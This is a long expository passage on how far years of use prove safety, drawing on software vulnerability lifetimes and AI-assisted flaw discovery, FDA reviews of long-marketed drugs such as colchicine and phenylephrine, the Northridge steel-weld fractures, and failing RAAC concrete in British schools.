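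The fall in reported flaws could mean that fewer flaws remained or that people were searching less. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that the reports don't show how many people looked, how long they spent or how skilled they were. Their estimate of the remaining flaws has a related weakness, because a model based on past discoveries can't count flaws that the search methods of the time couldn't find.

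Later measurements confirm that flaws often last for years. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues studied 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects. The flaws lasted about four years on average. Among the best-known projects, the average ranged from two years in the web browser Chromium to seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The researchers expected modern fuzzing tools, which came into wide use around 2016, to shorten the lives of memory-related flaws in Linux, but they saw no effect.

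The flaws' lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,501 days, so the chance of finding a flaw barely depends on how long it has already survived. Among flaws that someone eventually finds, a ten-year-old flaw has about the same chance of being found in the next year as a one-year-old flaw, roughly 22%.

In January 2026, a researcher at Pebblebed, a venture fund, traced about 125,000 fixed bugs of all kinds in the core of Linux. They had stayed hidden for 2.1 years on average, and the longest for 20.7 years. The count excludes bugs that nobody has found yet.

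Until 2026, such counts would have missed a flaw that had been in OpenBSD since 1998. It was in the code for TCP, the protocol most internet connections use to make sure data arrives. A receiving computer reports which ranges of bytes it has, and OpenBSD checked the end of each range but not the start. An attacker could set the start about two billion positions away from the real data. At that distance a subtraction overflowed, so the same number counted as both below one limit and above another, which should have been impossible. This crashed the machine, and the attacker could repeat it at will.

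Carlini and colleagues used Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, to find the flaw. They ran the model on OpenBSD's code about a thousand times, which cost under $20,000 in total and also uncovered several dozen other problems. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

In about a month of work, the model that found the FFmpeg flaw also found thousands of flaws in other software that it rated high or critical in severity. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Most of this software had been in use for years, and experts had repeatedly reviewed much of it.

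### A record of failed attacks

Cryptography has a better kind of track record than most software. Cryptographers publish their schemes and invite others to break them, so experts attack the schemes, which reveals far more about their security than millions of ordinary messages do. Academic researchers want to publish a successful attack because it can make them famous, so the public is fairly likely to hear of one. A spy agency that broke a cipher would keep it secret.

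Surviving years of attack doesn't prove that a technology has no serious faults. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They see no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and have not named the algorithms, so outsiders can't work out how many years of attack the weaknesses survived undetected.

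American officials had already warned publicly about the flaws on 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

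A thousand failed attacks on a cipher are good evidence about the next attack only if it resembles the earlier ones. According to the joint statement, cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but people made those attempts with the mathematical techniques and computers of their day. An AI model that can find new mathematics is a different kind of attacker, so the same cipher now operates under different conditions.

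In this case the newer technology seems safer. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, and plan to finish in the first half of 2027. These standards have been in use for less time than the cryptography they replace, but they rely on different mathematics, which the weaknesses don't affect.

### When age does bring improvement

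Years of searching for faults can make a product safer if someone repairs the ones found. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws from nine years of the web browser Firefox. In both products, the number of known flaws per million lines of code fell almost steadily from version to version. The newest versions look better than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws. But half of the flaws in the study came to light within about 16 months, so this delay can't easily explain all of OpenBSD's decline, which lasted two decades.

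Alexopoulos and colleagues found more mixed evidence. The average age of flaws at the time of repair rose by about 43 days a year. The researchers doubted that this was because developers were adding fewer new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, since the distribution of lifetimes had kept its exponential shape. But flawed code was younger on average than the rest of the code in the same project, and in Chromium the gap was widening. This suggests that lines of code that have survived years of scrutiny are less likely to contain a flaw.

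A drug can't improve in this way. Phenylpropanolamine was the same molecule in 2000 as in the 1930s, so research could reveal more about its risks but could not remove them. Software developers can remove a fault, but they may add others when they write new code. Shi and colleagues found that the density of flaws in new code varied widely from one version to the next, with no clear sign that today's developers write more secure code than their predecessors.

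## What did regulators learn when they tested old drugs?

Companies sold phenylpropanolamine for decades before anyone ran a study large enough to measure its risk, and most medicines of its generation also went on sale without such a study. Until 1938 an American company could sell a drug without showing that it was safe, and until 1962 without showing that it worked. The FDA later had to review thousands of products that doctors had been prescribing for years. Its findings are some of the best evidence on how much people can learn about a drug from long use.

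### What the law asked, and when

In 1937 an American company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibiotic, in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. The law did not require safety tests, and the company sold the liquid without one. More than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* explains that the act required companies to test new drugs for safety and submit the results before selling them.

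A grandfather clause exempted drugs from this rule if they were on the market before the act and their labels still carried the same claims about how to use them.

Between 1938 and 1962, the FDA approved drugs for safety only, and many products lacked even that approval. The agency let companies sell drugs that were "identical, related, or similar" to an approved one without a separate application. Other companies decided for themselves that experts generally recognised their products as safe.

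In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required new drugs to be effective as well as safe. It also told FDA to apply the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938 for safety alone. A second grandfather clause exempted some older products from the effectiveness rule, but only if no FDA approval covered them. As a result, manufacturers had to show that drugs already reviewed for safety worked, but did not always have to do so for drugs that had never been reviewed.

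### Few exemptions, thousands of unapproved drugs

Courts have read both grandfather clauses very narrowly. FDA's *Marketed Unapproved Drugs* (2011), a guide for its staff and industry, explains that a product can lose its exemption through a change in its formula, strength, dosage form, the way it is given, stated uses or intended patients. The company has to prove nothing has changed. Because most drugs have changed somehow since 1938, the agency believed very few still qualified.

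Far more products than that were on sale without approval. In 1984 FDA gave Congress a list of 5,150 such drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's List of Drugs Marketed Without Approved NDAs*. One group of about 2,400 consisted mostly of "grandfather" drugs first sold before 1938, including codeine, phenobarbital and the heart drug digitalis. Another 1,800 or so were waiting for a decision on their effectiveness. The remaining 950 included more than 400 vaccines and other biological products that didn't need this kind of approval because FDA licensed them separately. In 2011 the agency estimated that companies were still illegally selling "perhaps as many as several thousand" unapproved products, but admitted that its data were incomplete.

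FDA's *Questions and Answers Unapproved Drug Compliance Policy Guide (CPG)* attributes the delay to limited resources and the need to avoid shortages of essential drugs such as levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. It also states that years of illegal sale do not exempt a drug. So most medicines that people called grandfathered had no legal exemption. They stayed on sale because FDA had not yet acted against them, and their makers did not have to produce even the dated invoices that the agency asks cigarette companies for.

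### The Drug Efficacy Study

In 1966, FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. The academy organized 180 specialists into 30 panels, each covering a category such as allergy or heart disease. The academy's account, *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*, lists the panels' four sources: briefs from the companies, further evidence the panels requested from them, FDA's own files, and the medical literature. The panels judged whether good evidence already existed for each of more than 16,000 claims on the labels, and did not run trials themselves.

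FDA then reviewed the panels' reports, gave companies a chance to ask for a hearing, and issued its own decisions. By 1984, it had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products in this process effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still pending. Nearly a third of the products with a decision had failed, many after a decade or more on the market.

The study shows that doctors can prescribe a product for years without anyone checking the basic claim on its label. It tested effectiveness rather than safety, so its results do not mean that a third of old drugs were dangerous.

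"Not effective" meant that FDA had not found substantial evidence for a drug's claim, so the label also covered drugs that might have worked. The agency rejected pills that combined two asthma drugs, theophylline and ephedrine, because there was too little evidence that each ingredient contributed to the effect, according to Pink Sheet's *Theophylline-Ephedrine Combos Lack Evidence of Efficacy*. Theophylline alone does open the airways. But a product could stay on sale if only one of its claims held up, so the count of failed products probably understates how many claims failed.

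Edward Freis chaired one of the two panels on heart and circulation drugs. In *Cardiovascular Drugs* (1970), he wrote that the panels found many claims for about 300 products rested on "flimsy evidence", often a few testimonials. The panels could not find a conclusive trial of long-acting nitrites, pills that patients took every day to prevent angina, the chest pain of heart disease.

Angina shows why decades of prescribing had not settled whether old drugs worked. Attacks come and go from month to month, and anxious patients can mistake other pains for them. In one careful trial that Freis cited, half of the patients on a placebo reported fewer attacks over the first two to four months, and none of the long-acting pills did better. A doctor who prescribed such a pill would have seen many patients improve and could reasonably have credited the drug. Another ten years of prescribing would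 have produced more such cases, but still no comparison with similar patients who took something else.

Doctors had been right about some long-used drugs. Freis rated the evidence for digitalis, many diuretics and many blood-pressure drugs as good or excellent. Digitalis had been in use since the eighteenth century, but Freis based its rating on studies.

### 750 million doses

Some of the ineffective drugs also did harm. Panalba, made by the Upjohn Company, combined two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin, in a fixed ratio. *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969) reports that Upjohn's lawyer told a court that patients had taken 750 million doses since 1957, and that the company said 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed it.

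All 30 members of the five panels on anti-infective drugs wanted combinations such as Panalba off the market. They found no evidence that any of these combinations worked better than its ingredients given separately, and each exposed patients to a drug they might not need. FDA's commissioner estimated that one in five patients would have an allergic-type reaction to the novobiocin in Panalba. Most reactions were rashes, but a few patients suffered severe liver damage or blood disorders. Upjohn, which made Panalba, had reported 12 deaths among users, and FDA thought doctors grossly under-reported reactions to all drugs.

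In March 1969 an FDA inspector found studies of Panalba in Upjohn's files, from 1960 and earlier, that the company had been required to submit but had not. In a double-blind trial of 50 people with pneumonia, Panalba had worked no better than tetracycline alone. Other tests found that it put less of each antibiotic into the blood than that antibiotic did when taken alone. Upjohn replied that "no valid conclusions could be drawn" from the studies, and it sued to keep Panalba on sale while it argued its case. It lost, and the drug left the market in 1970.

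A trial of 50 patients could have missed a modest advantage. But it compared Panalba with tetracycline alone, a comparison that 750 million doses had not provided. When a patient on Panalba recovered from pneumonia, the doctor could not tell whether tetracycline by itself would have worked as well.

### E-Ferol and the limits of an old ingredient

The worst safety failure among the unapproved drugs involved a new product with a familiar ingredient. Companies had sold injectable vitamin E for premature babies since at least 1949. In 1983 another company introduced E-Ferol, a stronger intravenous version, without seeking FDA approval. The FDA wrote in its 2011 guide that about 100 infants had adverse reactions and 40 of them died, while the Federal Register notice *Termination of the Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drugs Initiative* (2021) gives 38 deaths and 43 serious injuries.

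Later research suggested that two polysorbates in E-Ferol, rather than vitamin E itself, were probably the main cause of the injuries. E-Ferol contained a relatively high concentration of these compounds, which keep the oily vitamin mixed with water. In the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, a trusted drug had likewise been dissolved in a deadly solvent. In both cases, the active ingredient had a track record in earlier forms, but that record did not show whether the new liquid was safe.

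The FDA treats a "drug" as the whole product, including its inactive ingredients and how it enters the body, and the Supreme Court accepted this definition in 1983. After E-Ferol, a congressional committee complained about the thousands of other unapproved drugs on sale, and the agency widened its enforcement policy to cover all unapproved prescription drugs.

Drugs with longer records also had safety problems. The Federal Register notice lists 665 reports of harm, including 93 deaths, in people taking unapproved quinine between 1969 and 2006. Labels on the unapproved versions did not fully describe the risks. The notice also lists 21 deaths between 1983 and 2006 among children under two who had taken carbinoxamine, an antihistamine. Companies had promoted it for small children although nobody had studied its safety or effectiveness in them. Such reports can't prove that the drugs caused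 each death, and nobody can calculate a death rate from them without knowing how many people took the drugs, but they were enough to show that these drugs needed better warnings.

### Colchicine, two thousand years later

In 2006 FDA began a more systematic effort, the Unapproved Drugs Initiative. The agency asked manufacturers to apply for approval and removed unapproved drugs from the market, starting with those that seemed most dangerous or least effective. To encourage applications, it offered the first company to win approval a chance to have the market to itself for a while. FDA would normally give unapproved competitors about a year before acting against them, and a second company might need longer than that to get its own approval.

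The best-known case is colchicine, a drug from the autumn crocus. Ancient physicians used the plant for painful joints, and doctors have long prescribed colchicine for gout, in which crystals inflame a joint. American companies sold the tablets for generations without FDA approval. This long history makes colchicine a strong test of whether age alone can settle how to use a medicine.

Doctors usually told patients with a gout attack to take a colchicine tablet every hour or so until the pain eased or diarrhoea set in. To win approval for its brand, Colcrys, the manufacturer tested this approach in a randomised trial led by the rheumatologist Robert Terkeltaub. One group took 4.8 milligrams over six hours, close to the usual regimen. A second took 1.8 milligrams within an hour, and a third took a placebo. The researchers counted the patients whose pain had at least halved after 24 hours without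 another painkiller.

| | High dose (4.8 mg) | Low dose (1.8 mg) | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at least halved | 33% | 38% | 16% |
| Diarrhoea | 77% | 23% | 14% |

Colchicine worked, as tradition held, but diarrhoea was more than three times as common on the customary high dose as on the low dose, with no visible gain in pain relief. The difference in diarrhoea is much too large to be chance. The comparison of pain relief is imprecise, because only 52 patients took the high dose and 74 the low dose. By a standard calculation, the high dose could be anywhere from about 12 percentage points better to about 22 points worse.

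Some specialists had already begun to recommend lower doses, but ordinary use was unlikely to show how the doses compared. A patient who took eight tablets and felt better the next day could not know that three would have been enough. Doctors treated diarrhoea as the signal to stop, so it looked like a normal part of treatment rather than a sign of overdose.

FDA's 2009 safety review found 117 reported deaths in people taking colchicine at ordinary doses, 60 of whom had also been taking clarithromycin, a common antibiotic. Clarithromycin blocks an enzyme and a transport protein that help clear colchicine from the body, so the drug can build up to a poisonous level even at an ordinary dose. Doctors had published cases before, but the new label gave prescribers instructions on which combinations to avoid and when to cut the dose.

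Ancient experience with colchicine could not have revealed this danger, because clarithromycin reached the American market only in the 1990s. A medicine's safety record becomes outdated whenever patients start taking something new with it, even if the medicine itself has not changed.

### What it cost to find out

FDA approved Colcrys in 2009 and ordered unapproved colchicine tablets off the market the following year. Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, had paid $0.24 per pill in 2008, after adjustment for inflation and rebates. The price rose to $4.20 after the approval and reached $4.66 in 2015, according to RheumNow's *Colchicine Approval Took a Huge Toll on CMS* (2020), which summarises a study by Natalie McCormick and colleagues. Medicaid's spending on colchicine rose by 2,833%.

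The trial lasted a week and enrolled 185 people. The high price came mostly from the monopoly granted as a reward for it. Colcrys received three years of exclusive rights for acute gout, and the manufacturer obtained patents that run until 2029. An editorial published with McCormick's study said the product had "provided no increased value". That seems too harsh, since a safer dose and a warning about fatal interactions are valuable. But FDA could also have applied both findings to the cheap tablets if somebody else had paid for the research.

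The price increase seems to have harmed patients. *Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years* (Ly, Giuriato and Song, 2023) examined insurance records of Americans with gout. The average price of a colchicine prescription rose from $11.25 in 2009 to $190.49 in 2011, and the patient's share rose from about $7 to $39. After adjustment for age, health and other factors, colchicine use fell by 17% in the first year and 27% over the whole period. Emergency visits for gout rose by 40%.

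Ly and colleagues had no comparison group, so something other than price may explain part of the rise in emergency visits. But the timing fits a price effect fairly well. Visits climbed until 2015, when new competitors arrived, and then fell somewhat. Patients also took 32% more allopurinol, a drug that prevents gout attacks, which was probably good for them.

Colchicine was an extreme case. Mezher (2017), in *Study Finds FDA Action on Unapproved Drugs Led to Higher Prices*, summarised a study by Ravi Gupta and colleagues of 34 classes of drugs that the FDA had targeted between 2006 and 2015. In the 26 classes with price data, the lowest wholesale price rose by a median of 37% from two years before the agency's action, or a voluntary approval, to two years after. Half of the 34 classes had a shortage in the two years before, and nearly three quarters had one in the two years after. The median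 duration of shortages rose from 31 days to 217.

The later Federal Register notice objected that the price figures came from a single observational study and ignored inflation. General inflation in those years would account for roughly 7 of the 37 percentage points. A more serious weakness is that shortages of many generic drugs, including ones FDA had approved long before, became more common around 2011, so the initiative may not have caused the whole increase.

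Gupta's study also shows that the initiative produced little new testing. Companies won approval for drugs in 19 of the 34 classes, but only two of those approvals relied on new clinical trials. The others relied on literature reviews or on studies showing that the body absorbs one version of a drug like another. Such evidence can improve a label, and the FDA also reviews how a company makes the drug. But if nobody has compared doses, this evidence can't show that the customary dose is too high.

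The higher price sometimes came with a better product. KFF Health News' *FDA Seeks a New Way to Review Old Drugs* describes L-cysteine, an amino acid in the intravenous feeds of premature babies. Its manufacturer removed potentially harmful metals from the product and won approval in 2019, and the price per millilitre rose from $0.24 to $8.24. Vasopressin, which raises blood pressure in intensive care, had been around since 1928. Its price rose by 1,644% after it was approved in 2014, but critics saw no comparable improvement.

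### Ending the initiative, and what followed

In November 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, announced the end of the initiative, citing prices and shortages. It also withdrew FDA's enforcement guide. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What's Old is Not New Again* noted that the department asked the public which drugs might qualify as grandfathered or as generally recognised as safe and effective. The announcement suggested that an active ingredient sold before 1938 could be enough for an exemption. Under that reading, a company could have put an old ingredient into a new solvent, as one did in 1937, and skipped the safety review.

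A new administration withdrew the announcement in May 2021, calling it "legally and factually inaccurate". According to the Federal Register notice, officials found no evidence that the department had told FDA beforehand. FDA did not restore the old guide, but it promised new guidance and said it would keep setting priorities by risk in the meantime. It credited the initiative with 45 actions since 2006 that had removed hundreds of potentially unsafe drugs. But KFF Health News reported that at least 1,500 unapproved drugs were still on sale in 2021.

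The review of drugs from 1938 to 1962 is also unfinished. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision, dated 27 May 2026, on pills combining oestrogens and androgens. The case's docket number dates from 1976. A few other cases remain open, including one on extended-release nitroglycerin, a long-acting drug related to the angina pills for which Freis's panels could not find good evidence. FDA policy allows drugs to stay on sale while their cases are open, so delay benefits the manufacturer.

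*Regulating Unapproved Drugs in the US* (Rao, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the review was often slow and led to shortages, lawsuits and higher prices, and that it is unlikely to be revived. The paper proposes a simpler way for old drugs to gain approval, with fixed deadlines.

### How Europe credits years of use

Under the "well-established use" route in European Union law, a company seeking approval for a medicine can skip its own animal tests and clinical trials if doctors in the EU have used the active substance for at least ten years. It must instead submit published research showing that the substance is effective and acceptably safe, and it must include unfavourable results. Regulators also consider how widely doctors have used the substance and how much scientists have studied it. The company still has to prove the quality of its own product.

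This route is closer to a proven-in-use argument than to grandfathering, because ten years of use without published studies would not be enough. It has the same limitation as most of the American approvals in Gupta's study. A literature review can confirm what researchers already know about a drug, but it would not have supplied the missing comparison of colchicine doses.

A second European route, for traditional herbal medicines, relies much more on length of use. It requires 30 years of medicinal use, normally including 15 in the EU. Companies don't have to run clinical trials, and the product's effect need only be "plausible" on the basis of long experience. In return, the law restricts the route to remedies for complaints that people can treat without a doctor, and it excludes injections. The label must state that the approved use is based only on long-standing use, so buyers can see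 that the remedy hasn't been proved effective.

The rules are stricter about safety. The company must submit an expert's review of the safety data, meet the usual manufacturing standards and report side effects, and the regulator can demand further tests. Plants containing aristolochic acid would easily meet the 30-year requirement, but a regulator must refuse a product that could be harmful. The European Medicines Agency's herbal committee also expects laboratory tests for DNA damage before it recommends a plant for the EU's official list. These tests can reveal a cancer risk without waiting for patients to fall ill.

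### A decongestant that didn't work

American regulators also reexamined nonprescription medicines. There were hundreds of thousands of these products in 1972, so FDA reviewed about 1,000 active ingredients rather than each product. Expert panels sorted the ingredients into three groups: safe and effective, not safe and effective, and in need of more study. A company can sell a product with an accepted ingredient without individual approval if it follows the conditions in FDA's published monograph.

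The decongestant phenylephrine passed this review. According to ACEP Now's *What Happened to Phenylephrine*, FDA provisionally accepted it in 1985 and made the acceptance final in 1994, but left out phenylpropanolamine because of concern about strokes. Phenylephrine became much more common after 2006, when a law against illegal methamphetamine production moved its rival pseudoephedrine behind the pharmacy counter. By 2022 Americans were spending about $1.8 billion a year on products containing phenylephrine.

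The early studies behind phenylephrine's acceptance were small and gave mixed results. Later researchers found that less than 1% of a swallowed dose reaches the blood in active form, because the gut and liver break down the rest. In a trial published in 2015, 539 adults with hay fever took either a placebo or doses of 10 to 40 milligrams for a week. Even four times the usual dose did not relieve congestion significantly better than the placebo. In September 2023, the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0 that the evidence did not support the standard oral dose.

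Neither the FDA nor its advisory committee raised safety concerns about oral phenylephrine at the recommended dose, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA Clarifies Results of Recent Advisory Committee Meeting on Oral Phenylephrine*. Buyers were unlikely to notice that the drug wasn't working, since many products with phenylephrine also contain a painkiller or an antihistamine that makes people feel better.

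In November 2024 the FDA proposed removing oral phenylephrine from the monograph for cold medicines, saying it is "not effective". The agency accepted public comments on the proposal (*Proposed Administrative Order OTC000036*) until 7 May 2025. The proposal does not affect nasal sprays, which deliver the drug directly to the nose. Companies may still sell the pills and syrups unless the agency issues a final order.

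## Why do old buildings escape new safety codes, and what has that hidden?

A building that was lawful when it was built may usually stay as it is, whatever engineers have learned since. It can lose this exemption if its owner changes the structure, much as an American drug can lose an old exemption if its maker changes the formula. This practice, called grandfathering, spares owners a large expense, since strengthening an old frame costs far more than designing a new one differently.

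### What ends the exemption

Many American states and cities base their rules on the International Existing Building Code, a model code that the International Code Council publishes for local governments to adopt and amend. The 2024 edition covers repairing, altering, adding to or moving a building, and changing its occupancy, such as by turning a warehouse into a school. An owner who does none of these things rarely has to meet a newer structural rule.

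When an owner alters an old building, the requirements grow with the size of the job. The most flexible of the code's three routes applies particular provisions only if the scale of the work warrants them, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2016). In recent editions, altering more than half of the floor area triggers the most demanding set. Separately, if an alteration raises the earthquake load on part of the frame by more than 10% relative to its strength, the engineer generally has to show that the structure meets a set earthquake standard. A change of use requires a similar check if it moves the building into a higher risk category.

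An exception in the 2018 edition, also from the International Code Council, lets officials accept some alterations that meet only the laws in force when the building was built. New structural members must still meet the current code, and the exception doesn't cover major work in flood zones.

The main threshold for repairs is "substantial structural damage". Damage usually qualifies if it has cut a storey's resistance to sideways force by more than a third. Below that threshold, the owner may restore the building using the same materials and strengths as before. If the damage is substantial, an engineer must evaluate the whole building, and the owner may have to strengthen it, though often to a lower standard than a new building.

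Earlier American codes based the test on repair costs instead. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Current Code and Repair of Damaged Buildings*, repairs costing more than 50% of a building's value required upgrading the whole building to the standard for new construction, while repairs below 25% could usually restore the original construction. For a $10 million building, a $2 million repair would usually have left the old design in place, while a $6 million repair would have ended the exemption. The newer test is closer to what matters for safety, but Insurance Journal (2007) pointed out that it requires detailed engineering studies to determine whether damaged buildings have passed the threshold.

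Both kinds of threshold depend on the owner's plans or existing damage. A dangerously weak building can therefore go unexamined for as long as it stands if nobody renovates it and no earthquake damages it. Owners also have a reason to keep projects just under the limit.

### A joint that ordinary days never tested

On 17 January 1994, a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck the Northridge area of Los Angeles. It cracked welded steel moment-frame buildings, which engineers had considered among the safest in the city.

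A moment frame resists sideways force without diagonal braces because rigid joints hold its beams and columns at right angles. In the usual joint, welds attached the top and bottom flanges of an I-shaped beam to the face of the column. Bolts fastened the beam's web, the upright plate between the flanges, to a small steel tab on the column.

Engineers expected a severe earthquake to damage these frames by permanently bending the ends of the beams, which would absorb energy without snapping. They thought a joint could rotate about one degree in this way without losing much strength. Building codes relied on this and let designers give the frame only a fraction of the strength it would need to survive a severe earthquake without bending permanently. The building's safety therefore depended on the beams bending before the welds broke.

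Furniture, people and ordinary wind put far less load on the steel than it takes to bend it permanently. Under these loads, a joint that would snap when the steel reached that point behaves the same as one that would stretch, so years of normal use could not show which joints would snap.

Many engineers nevertheless believed that the frames were almost invulnerable. *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, by Reis and Bonowitz, traces this belief to the record of older buildings. Steel-framed buildings had done well in the earthquakes in San Francisco in 1906, Santa Barbara in 1925 and Long Beach in 1933, but none of them had welded moment frames. The essential parts of the modern system came together only around 1970, and builders put up more structural steel in Los Angeles County in the 1980s than in the previous two decades combined. Reports after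 earthquakes used "steel frame" for every kind of steel construction, so the newer design got credit for the older buildings' performance. Substantial equivalence also relies on an older design's record, but here nobody had formally compared the two designs.

The welded frames went through several moderate earthquakes in the 1970s and 1980s. According to STRUCTURE magazine, inspectors looked briefly at the frames after each one and found most of them apparently undamaged, which made engineers more confident. People found a few fractures in 1971 and 1989 but did not understand their significance or publicize them. The SAC Joint Venture's *SAC Phase 1 Analytical Studies of Building Performance* reports interviews with engineers after Northridge. None of them had expected the joints to break in a brittle way, though a few admitted to some earlier scepticism.

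### Cracks behind the fireproofing

After the Northridge earthquake, many frames with cracked joints still stood straight, and their walls and ceilings had little damage. To find the cracks, inspectors had to strip away finishes and fireproofing and examine the joints one by one, which was expensive even if they found nothing.

Most fractures started at the weld between the beam's bottom flange and the column. Some ran through the weld, and others tore a piece out of the column or continued across it. *Lessons from damage to steel buildings during the Northridge earthquake* describes damage ranging from cracks that only non-destructive testing could reveal to completely severed columns. The damaged buildings had between one and 26 storeys, and some were 30 years old while others were still under construction.

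Some joints broke while the rest of the frame had hardly begun to bend, and some of the buildings had been shaken less than their designers had allowed for. Inspectors then went back to buildings that had been through the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco and found damaged joints in at least five. Most of this damage had gone unnoticed for about five years. The earlier record was therefore weak evidence of safety, because the buildings had had little exposure to strong earthquakes and damage was likely to be missed.

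The damage was less severe than people first feared. No welded moment frame collapsed, none of the fractures caused a death or serious injury, and half of the inspected buildings had no damage to their joints. Early estimates were too high, probably in part because inspectors counted flaws left by the original welders. The SAC Joint Venture's damage survey identified a separate pattern limited to discontinuities at the weld root. But at least one building was in such bad condition that demolition was more practical than repair.

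### How many years count?

Seismic codes have often used a design earthquake with a return period of about 475 years, meaning that shaking at least that strong reaches a given site once in 475 years on average. If such earthquakes arrive at random, the chance that a building has experienced one after t years is

1 − e^(−t/475)

A frame that has stood for 25 years with no recorded failure has about a 95% chance of never having faced the earthquake load its joints were supposed to survive. After 40 years, the chance is still about 92%. Even weaker shaking, with a return period of 72 years, has only a 29% chance of occurring within 25 years.

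More buildings add less evidence when they stand close together, because a single earthquake tests nearly all of them at once. A thousand frames that have each stood for 25 years have 25,000 building-years between them, which would correspond to about 53 severe tests if they were scattered across separate earthquake zones. But with all of them close together in one city, there is still about a 95% chance that none has had a severe test.

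### What the laboratory knew

Laboratory tests had given better warning than the buildings in use. In the late 1960s, researchers showed that the welded joint could bend a long way, but some of the welds fractured. In tests on large beams in the early 1990s, nearly 80% of the specimens failed at the bottom weld. Reis and Bonowitz concluded that the joint had performed in the earthquake much as it had in twenty years of laboratory tests.

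Builders had also changed the design faster than researchers could test it. Early frames had rigid joints almost everywhere, so each beam could be fairly small, and much of the early testing used small beams. As labour became more expensive, builders made fewer joints rigid and used larger beams at those joints, which put more strain on each weld. The building code still prescribed the same standard joint, even for beam sizes that nobody had tested.

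The SAC Joint Venture, a partnership of Californian engineers and universities with federal funding, then ran a research programme that included more than 120 full-scale tests. It found several weaknesses that compounded one another:

- Stress was highest where the beam met the column, which was also the weakest part of the assembly.
- Welders often worked sitting on top of the beam and had to interrupt the bottom weld at the web, which left defects in the middle of it.
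- A steel backing bar, usually left in place, hid those defects from view, and ultrasonic testing often missed them.
- The weld metal in common use since the mid-1960s had low resistance to cracking.
- Newer steel was often stronger than the specification, so the beam might not bend before the weld broke.

An emergency code change in 1994 required builders to test joint designs under repeated loading. The Federal Emergency Management Agency published interim guidance that became the de facto standard for repairs. It later published design criteria for new buildings and advice on upgrading old ones. In one of the newer designs, fabricators trim the beam's flanges a short distance from the column so that the beam bends there, which reduces the strain on the weld.

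The new rules for joints did not apply to most existing frames. An undamaged building from 1985 could generally keep its old joints, although engineers now knew what was wrong with them. Los Angeles left such frames out of its 2015 retrofit ordinance, but in 2017 Santa Monica and West Hollywood ordered owners to evaluate them and, if necessary, strengthen them.

### Concrete with a thirty-year life

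The welds in Los Angeles were faulty from the start, but a structure can also be sound at first and become dangerous with age. In that case, a long record of use may be a reason for concern.

British builders used reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) in schools and other public buildings from the 1950s to the mid-1990s, often as planks for flat roofs. Its air bubbles make it light and easy to install, but it is porous and has only thin steel bars. The Ministry of Defence safety alert *Failure of Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete RAAC Planks* gives the planks an estimated life of 30 years. It attributes low strength to water, misplaced bars and planks that rest on too narrow a support, so some of the faults date from construction.

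The formulas for failure-free records assume a constant failure rate, which is wrong for a material that decays. Suppose a roof's failure rate doubles every ten years. Expected failures over the first four decades are then proportional to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, and those in the fifth decade alone to 16, so a roof could go forty years without failing and then enter a decade with more expected failures than the previous four combined.

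Warnings about RAAC roof planks came early. Many planks from the 1960s failed in the 1980s, and owners demolished a large proportion of them, according to *Failure of Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete (RAAC) Planks* (2019), an alert from SCOSS, a British committee on structural safety. The Concrete Centre (2023), an industry body, notes that a government-funded report in 1996 advised yearly inspection of panels in visibly poor condition. But in the 1990s SCOSS thought that the deterioration did not generally make the planks unsafe, according to the Built Environment Journal.

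Surveyors expected a failing plank to sag or crack first. Rushton (2019), in *Identifying problematic RAAC planks*, reported that newer investigations had found a much more serious risk of sudden failure. One broken plank in a school outside England stayed wedged in place, so government experts had two days to examine it. They concluded they would not have rated it "critical" before it failed.

Some failures also went unreported. In 2017 an engineer investigated the collapse of a RAAC roof over an empty classroom, where alterations had left the planks with too little support. The engineer reported it to the national scheme only after reading the 2019 alert, according to CROSS's *Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety newsletter 58*. Other schools with the same planks could not learn from the collapse during those two years.

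The roof of Singlewell Primary School in Kent collapsed in July 2018, and the Department for Education then urged school owners to check their buildings. The House of Commons Education Committee's *Foundations of Learning* (2026) recounts what followed. The department added reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) to its survey of school buildings in 2021 and sent owners a questionnaire in 2022. In the summer of 2023, panels that a visual inspection would have classed as non-critical collapsed in two schools and a commercial building. On 31 August, days before the new school year, the department told schools to vacate every space with RAAC unless they had already made it safe. Nineteen schools delayed the start of term, and four taught entirely online.

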